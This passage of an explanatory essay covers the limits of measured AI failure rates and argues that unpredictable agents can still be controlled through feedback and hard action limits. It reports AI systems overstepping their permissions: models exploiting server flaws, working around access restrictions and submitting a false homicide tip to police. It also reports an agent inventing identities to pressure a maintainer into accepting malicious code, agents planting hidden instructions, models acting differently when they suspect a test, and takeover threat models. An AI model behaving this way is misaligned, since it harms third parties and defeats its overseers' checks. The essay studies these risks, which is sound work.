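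Buying from several suppliers would help if their models had different weaknesses. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that similar behaviour in models from several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training.

### People who choose the inputs

A failure rate is an average over some collection of inputs, and an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. If one prompt in a million makes an agent reveal customers' addresses, ordinary users will cause a leak about once in a million conversations, while someone who has found the prompt can cause one every time. An attacker without such a prompt can keep trying. A request that works only 0.2% of the time has an 86% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

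Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in October 2025 how misleading measured rates can be. They designed attacks specifically for each of 12 published defences for language models. Most of these defences had let almost no attacks through in their developers' tests, but against most of the 12, more than 90% of the new attacks succeeded. The original figures were probably accurate for the attacks the developers had tried.

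Attackers can also be AI agents. Stokel-Walker reports that during AISI's test, agents planted hidden instructions intended to manipulate AI coding systems. An operator whose agent reads public web pages should therefore expect some of its inputs to come from other agents.

The usual response is worst-case testing, in which skilled people or other models search for the input that does the most damage. This is the right kind of test for an agent that strangers can reach, and the failures it finds are useful because developers can fix them. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. It has no equivalent of the $3/n$ bound because the attempts are not a random sample, and a better searcher with more time might find a failure.

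Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed in everyday use. A company that assumed every successful attack would happen daily would never release anything. It needs to estimate how many people will attack, how hard they will try and how much they could gain. These are forecasts about people, and testing the agent can't provide them.

### Models that recognise a test

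A failure rate measured in tests is a poor estimate of the rate elsewhere if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this problem in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a test, and their experiments showed that treating the situation as a test made covert actions rarer. They couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

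In Anthropic's simulations of the hacking incidents, the effect seems to go the other way. In every run with severe harm, the model considered something about the situation fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Since the environment really was a simulation, the measured rate might be higher than the rate in real use. A test that models can recognise may therefore give a rate that is too high or too low, so a safety margin on one side can't correct for it.

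Harmful behavior in a simulation also matters. If a model misbehaves only when it believes that nothing is real, its rate of harm in the real world depends on how often it mistakenly believes this. Mythos 5 made this mistake in the PyPI incident. Anthropic reran the model from points within that incident and changed the evidence it could see. Clearer evidence that the internet was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. What the model wrote about its situation therefore predicted its actions poorly.

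Developers respond by making tests more realistic. Replaying real conversations works well, as OpenAI's figures in the previous section show, because models rarely mistake them for tests. Realism is harder to achieve for agents that act over many hours. In Anthropic's tests, a language model wrote the messages sent by simulated people, and a capable model may notice this. Anthropic says that building tests that are representative of behaviour in real use is an open research problem.

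Tests in the real world are the most realistic, but they can do real damage. AISI gave its agents internet access to measure their full abilities. One agent researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented online identities and tried to pressure one maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### A false tip to the police

Another test on the live internet led to the best-known case of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four types of unintended behaviour. Claude models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government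 agencies.

One of the forms was a page for tips about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message the model sent on 18 July. In it, the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

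The tip did little damage. It was marked as spam and never reached the centre that vets tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The company described the real-world impact of all its reported cases as minimal. The police called the delay unacceptable and said their own safeguards did not make the matter less serious. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they also pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

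Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. Anthropic runs a very large number of tests, and from its position a harmless false tip is a rare and minor failure. But even if it had happened only once in a million test pages, the other 999,999 would have been of no use to the Philadelphia police or the victim's family, so they had no benefit to weigh against the false tip. They also hadn't agreed to take part in the test. A low rate is a good answer for someone who receives the benefits of all the runs and bears the harm from all the mistakes, but here the people who bore the risk did not receive the benefits.

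*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports a low rate for some of this behaviour. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which still allows almost 100 attempts per million. One of the cases in the October report involved this model. It couldn't reach a tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there. That one attempt presumably mattered more to the university than the model's other completions did.

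A forecast of the individual action would have been easy to act on. Nobody could have predicted which of the random pages would cause trouble, but a few seconds before Haiku 4.5 submitted the form, the form's text and destination were fixed, and a person who saw them would have stopped the submission. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The classifier for detecting escapes from a test environment might not have helped, because Haiku 4.5 was supposed to use the internet in this test.

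The forecaster's definition of the event would also have mattered. Anthropic thinks that Haiku 4.5 was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, a forecast of how often the model lies to get what it wants could have been perfectly accurate and still have failed to predict the tip. "Submits false information to a public authority" is a better event to forecast here, because it doesn't depend on the model's motive.

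Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. In the company's tests, the new tools blocked every case in the report, but it built them after finding those cases, so the result is only weak evidence that they would block a new one.

The police could also have used a rate to judge how carefully to screen future tips, but they didn't get one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't disclose the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed, or the share of runs affected. The company was still searching a much larger set of transcripts, so the July tip may be the only one of its kind or just the first one found.

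## Does unpredictability make an agent uncontrollable?

Whether an unpredictable agent is uncontrollable depends on what control means. Several writers conclude that if nobody can predict what an advanced agent will do, nobody can control it either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In one of its examples, the goal is to keep an office within 2°C of 20°C. Someone who keeps it there controls the temperature, even if they can't say when the heating will come on tomorrow. In the same sense, controlling an agent means keeping the results of its actions within chosen bounds.

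Controlling an agent doesn't require predicting each of its actions. A shepherd can move a flock to the next field without knowing where each sheep will step, and a delivery company can deliver its parcels on time while its drivers decide how to drive. People can also predict things they can't control. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can't change it.

Some definitions make prediction part of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts control as lost when developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system, so unpredictability alone could qualify. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly refers to AI objectives that operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, requires complete control to include full prediction of an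 AI's actions. Under Haider's definition, nobody completely controls an unpredictable agent, whether or not it will do any damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a more useful definition here, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

### The argument from unpredictability

Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, give a clear version of the argument:

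1. To control a superintelligent AI, people must be able to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions.
2. Nobody can accurately and consistently predict the specific actions of such a system.
3. Therefore nobody can control it.

An opinion piece in Scientific American says that our inability to predict AI's future actions "nixes any hope" of controlling it as it gets smarter. Musiolik only asks whether agents with unpredictable decisions can be controlled.

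The claim that nobody can predict a superintelligence rests on the copying argument, which rules out only perfect prediction of every action. This would make a superintelligence uncontrollable only if control required such perfect prediction. It is much more plausible that control requires only a rough forecast of what an intervention will do, and the copying argument doesn't show that such forecasts are impossible.

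*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects formal results that might support the stronger requirement. One is the physicist David Wolpert's proof that controlling something implies being able to infer things about it. This is easy to accept for the quantity under control. Someone who reliably keeps an office at 20°C can predict that it will be 20°C tomorrow, without necessarily being able to predict the weather or when the heating will switch on. Wolpert also proved that no control device can work perfectly in all situations, but few operators need perfect control in every situation.

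Yampolskiy adds a paradox about an AI that carries out every order literally. If someone orders it to disobey, it can't consistently obey or disobey. This shows that some orders contradict themselves, which matters little to an operator who never gives them. Yampolskiy concludes that complete control is incompatible with complete safety. That may well be true, but people don't have complete control over cars or power stations either.

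### Control without a forecast

A thermostat controls a room's temperature without forecasting the weather. It measures the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heating on or off. If the room cools down, the thermostat responds in the same way whether the cause is a cold wind or an open window. This is feedback control, in which each correction depends on a measurement of what has happened.

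A thermostat's design does assume that heating makes the room warmer. The cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot regulate it. But a thermostat is a useful regulator with a very crude model. To control an agent, people need to know enough about it to keep the results they care about within bounds, which may be far less than they would need to know to reproduce its decisions.

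Feedback has limits. Chin and colleagues point out that the heating must be powerful enough for a blizzard, and that a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year is useless. Ashby noticed that a controller that reacts only to errors can't eliminate them entirely, because it learns about disturbances through those errors and would receive no information if it worked perfectly.

Feedback is enough to control an office's temperature because a brief drop to 19°C does no harm. But it comes too late when an agent wrongly deletes a company's database. The operator has to prevent the deletion, which requires either a forecast or a rule that blocks it.

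### Holding a chaotic system in place

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that feedback can work very well on chaotic systems, even though small errors in them grow quickly. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating patterns, but it never stays on one because the slightest error throws it off. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to a chosen pattern by itself, then keep it there with small, carefully timed corrections.

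The logistic map, $x \to 4x(1-x)$, makes this easy to calculate. The simplest repeating pattern is to stay at 0.75, since $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. If $x$ is off by a small error $e$, the error doubles and changes sign at the next step. Suppose a controller can measure $x$ and briefly change the factor 4 to $4 + \delta$. At 0.75, $x(1-x)$ is 3/16, so the next error is approximately

$$e' \approx -2e + \tfrac{3}{16}\,\delta.$$

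The controller wants this to be zero, so it chooses

$$\delta = \tfrac{32}{3}\,e \approx 10.7\,e.$$

The general formula in *Controlling Chaos*, a set of Caltech lecture notes, gives the same result. Both runs in the table start at 0.76, an error of 0.01.

| Step | $x$ without control | $x$ with control | Factor the controller uses next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7600 | 0.7600 | 4.1067 |
| 1 | 0.7296 | 0.7491 | 3.9899 |
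| 2 | 0.7891 | 0.7500 | 3.9999 |
| 3 | 0.6656 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |
| 4 | 0.8903 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |
| 5 | 0.3907 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |

The first correction changes the factor by 2.7% and the second by 0.25%. After that the corrections are tiny.

Control also works with imperfect measurements. If the controller's reading of $x$ is wrong by 0.001, the next value will be off by about 0.002. The next correction uses a new reading, so the errors don't accumulate. The controller can therefore hold the map near 0.75 for a million steps, even though a single reading that accurate is enough to forecast only about seven steps, as the earlier runs from 0.300 and 0.301 showed.

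The method requires waiting. If the factor may change by at most 0.1, the controller can act only when $x$ is within about 0.009 of 0.75. From a random starting point, $x$ takes about 145 steps on average to get that close. Making the limit ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times longer. Ott and colleagues also found that random noise can occasionally knock a system out of the controlled region. It then wanders chaotically until it happens to return.

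Such small corrections are powerful because the system is sensitive. With a factor of 2.8, the logistic map isn't chaotic and settles at 0.643. Raising the factor to 2.9 moves it to 0.655, and a small change can't do much more than that. With a factor of 4, the map is chaotic, and changes of the same size can hold it at 0.75, make it alternate between 0.345 and 0.905, or keep it in any of many other patterns. Ott and colleagues therefore say that chaos "can be a great advantage" and suggest building it into systems that must serve several purposes.

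A controller can estimate the numbers it needs by observing the system, so it doesn't need the system's equations. Physicists did this with a real chaotic system and switched it between two patterns at will. However, the timing of each intervention has to be based on measurements. Caltech's notes describe an early application to heart muscle in which electrical pulses at the expected interval did not produce a regular beat. Producing one required pulses timed by an analysis of the preceding beats.

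A chaotic agent is not necessarily uncontrollable. An operator may even be able to control it with unusually little effort.

### What the examples take for granted

Thermostats and the controlled map work under favourable conditions. The controller has a specified target and can measure the relevant state, its corrections arrive before errors grow too large, and the system doesn't counteract those corrections. With learned agents, at least one of these conditions is often missing.

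**Measurement.** A company that runs an agent can record every number inside it, which is far more than physicists can usually measure, but to control the agent it needs to know whether the results are acceptable. That is easy to judge for the size of a refund and hard for a long computer program with a subtle flaw. In the programming experiment described earlier, AI reviewers were confident in most of the solutions that turned out to be wrong, so an operator who relied on their reviews would have seen no error to correct in those cases.

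According to Caltech's notes, a single adjustable setting is typically enough to stabilise a system, even one that can drift in several directions, if the setting affects all the unstable directions. An operator who can only change an agent's instructions may be unable to influence everything that goes wrong.

If errors double at every step and corrections come ten steps late, an error grows about a thousandfold before it is corrected. For systems that change too fast for the original method, *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) proposes calculating each correction one or more cycles in advance. The controller then needs a forecast, but only as far ahead as its own delay.

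Software agents are easier to control than the weather in one respect, because an operator can make an agent wait for approval before it acts. Waiting takes time and money, however, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* mentions competitive pressure as a reason people may hand important decisions to AI systems. Without an approval step, errors can go unnoticed for a long time, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police did for 72 days.

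The target for an office is a number, but many people want an agent to "handle complaints well", which is much harder to specify. A shop might measure the share of complaints closed within a day, but an agent can keep this number high by closing complaints without solving them. Feedback would then keep the measured result within bounds while the result the shop cares about got worse.

These problems are serious but mostly familiar from managing people and machines. Operators can improve their measurements, slow an agent down and revise a bad target.

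### An agent that works against its controller

The argument for loss of control is strongest when the agent opposes the corrections. A weak chess player facing Deep Blue can measure the state perfectly by looking at the board, can make a correction after each of Deep Blue's moves, and has a clear target in checkmate, but will still lose.

Unlike the weather that a thermostat compensates for, a capable agent with its own goals might look for its operator's weaknesses. As the airport example showed, such an agent's results are predictable because it corrects deviations from its path. It may treat the operator's attempt to change its course as another deviation to correct, just as a driver finds a way round a closed road. The operator and the agent are then both using feedback, and whichever plans better has the advantage.

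Unpredictability matters because the operator has to prepare for strategies they cannot foresee, but it isn't enough by itself to cause a loss of control. The danger comes from superior skill combined with a conflicting goal. A chess opponent that moves at random is unpredictable, but even a weak player can usually beat it. Someone with Deep Blue on their team can be just as unable to predict its moves as an opponent would be, but has no reason to worry about them.

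Control can fail even when an agent has no objection to being controlled. Haider discusses a proposal by Nate Soares and colleagues to make an AI indifferent to being switched off. Such an AI has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to use resources to keep the switch working. It might therefore build a successor that nobody can switch off, because including a switch would take resources.

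How close current agents are to this situation is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that loss of control would require advanced capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and a tendency to use them harmfully. In February 2026, it found early signs of these capabilities, but not at the necessary level, and noted that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Developers have since released stronger models, and the UK institute later found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the report's assessment.

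The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks we would have roughly zero chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but he is more optimistic about the machines we build because we get to design them. Yampolskiy replies that safety researchers make up only about 1% of the people at a major AI conference. He estimates that even if they are ten times as productive as the others, they have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, so it will probably not be designed for safety.

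This estimate is not very convincing, because it treats the builder of the first such system as a random draw from the conference. A company can also employ safety researchers without having them do all the work. A better reply to Russell is that nobody writes the rule by which a learned agent acts, so its makers can choose the training but must then find out what goals it has produced. They are in a better position than someone who finds an alien machine, but a worse one than an engineer who designed every part.

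### Approving an agent without knowing its actions

Anyone who designs an agent more capable than themselves has to decide whether to run it before they know what it will do. Arbital derives this from Vinge's Principle, the limit described earlier on predicting a more capable agent's exact moves. An AI system that builds its own successor also has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, what its internal state will be or how it will act.

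People may approve an agent's decisions because they are confident it will reach its goal, as Deep Blue's makers expected it to win without knowing which moves it would make. That confidence doesn't justify approval if the goal is wrong. If the airport driver secretly wants to go to the beach, greater skill makes it more certain that the passenger will end up there. Having the right goal isn't enough either. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and argues that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects.

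The alternative is to guarantee something about every action that the agent is allowed to take. If $A(s)$ is the set of permitted actions in situation $s$, $r(s,a)$ the result of action $a$, and $B$ the set of acceptable results, the designer wants to show that

$$r(s,a) \in B \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } a \in A(s).$$

This statement doesn't refer to the agent's actual choice. In Arbital's terms, a successor's actions should appear only "inside quantifiers", which are logical expressions such as "for every".

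Suppose the payment system rejects any refund from the complaints agent that is above €50 or would bring the day's total above €1,000. The shop then can't lose more than €1,000 a day through refunds, even if the agent makes mistakes or deliberately tries to cause losses, and nobody has to predict which refunds it will issue. This guarantee depends on the payment system working properly and on the agent being unable to change the limits.

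Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the payment system only has to check one proposed refund at a time. Yampolskiy quotes a more pessimistic assessment that filtering an AI's actions is only "marginally more feasible" than verifying the AI itself. The main difficulty is that nobody has a complete model of how actions lead to results in the world.

That objection is much stronger for some actions than for others. A refund costs the amount paid, but the effects of an email depend on who reads it and what they do next, so nobody can list all the harmless emails. Guarantees of this kind are therefore most useful where the results are simple, as with limits on spending, file access or the speed of a robot arm.

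Such limits also make agents less useful. If a shop's agent can refund at most €50, a person has to handle the customer whose €900 sofa never arrived. Chin and colleagues describe the same trade-off in a delivery company, where giving drivers more discretion helps them deal with unexpected problems but also gives them more opportunities to act against the company's goals. The pressure to loosen the limits will probably be greatest for the most capable agents, because they can do the most with the extra freedom.

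### When one system has to trust another

Haider explains an obstacle to replacing fixed limits with a proof that the agent's own reasoning is reliable. The example is Deep Thought 1, a machine that takes only actions it can prove to have good consequences. It aims to build a more powerful successor, Deep Thought 2, whose exact actions it can't predict. It could approve the design if it could prove that whenever Deep Thought 2 proves an action is good, the action really is good.

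Löb's theorem prevents any consistent formal system of the usual kind from proving its own general reliability. If such a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" for some statement $P$, then it can already prove $P$. A system that could prove that conditional for every $P$ could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. The same problem arises when a system tries to prove the reliability of a successor that reasons at least as powerfully.

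This restricts proofs of trustworthiness, but it doesn't affect the refund limits, because they don't depend on the agent's reasoning being right. People can still trust a system based on evidence, as they trust a calculator they haven't verified.

Haider concludes that people should give up on perfect containment and manage the risk, for example by monitoring systems while they run and keeping humans involved in decisions. Hunt and Yampolskiy think that merely probable safety is unacceptable when the stakes are so high, and call for a pause in the development of superintelligence. Which response is right depends heavily on whether people could recover from the first serious failure. If so, they could correct their methods as they went along, but if not, even a small chance of failure could be too high, however well anyone could predict the agent's individual actions.
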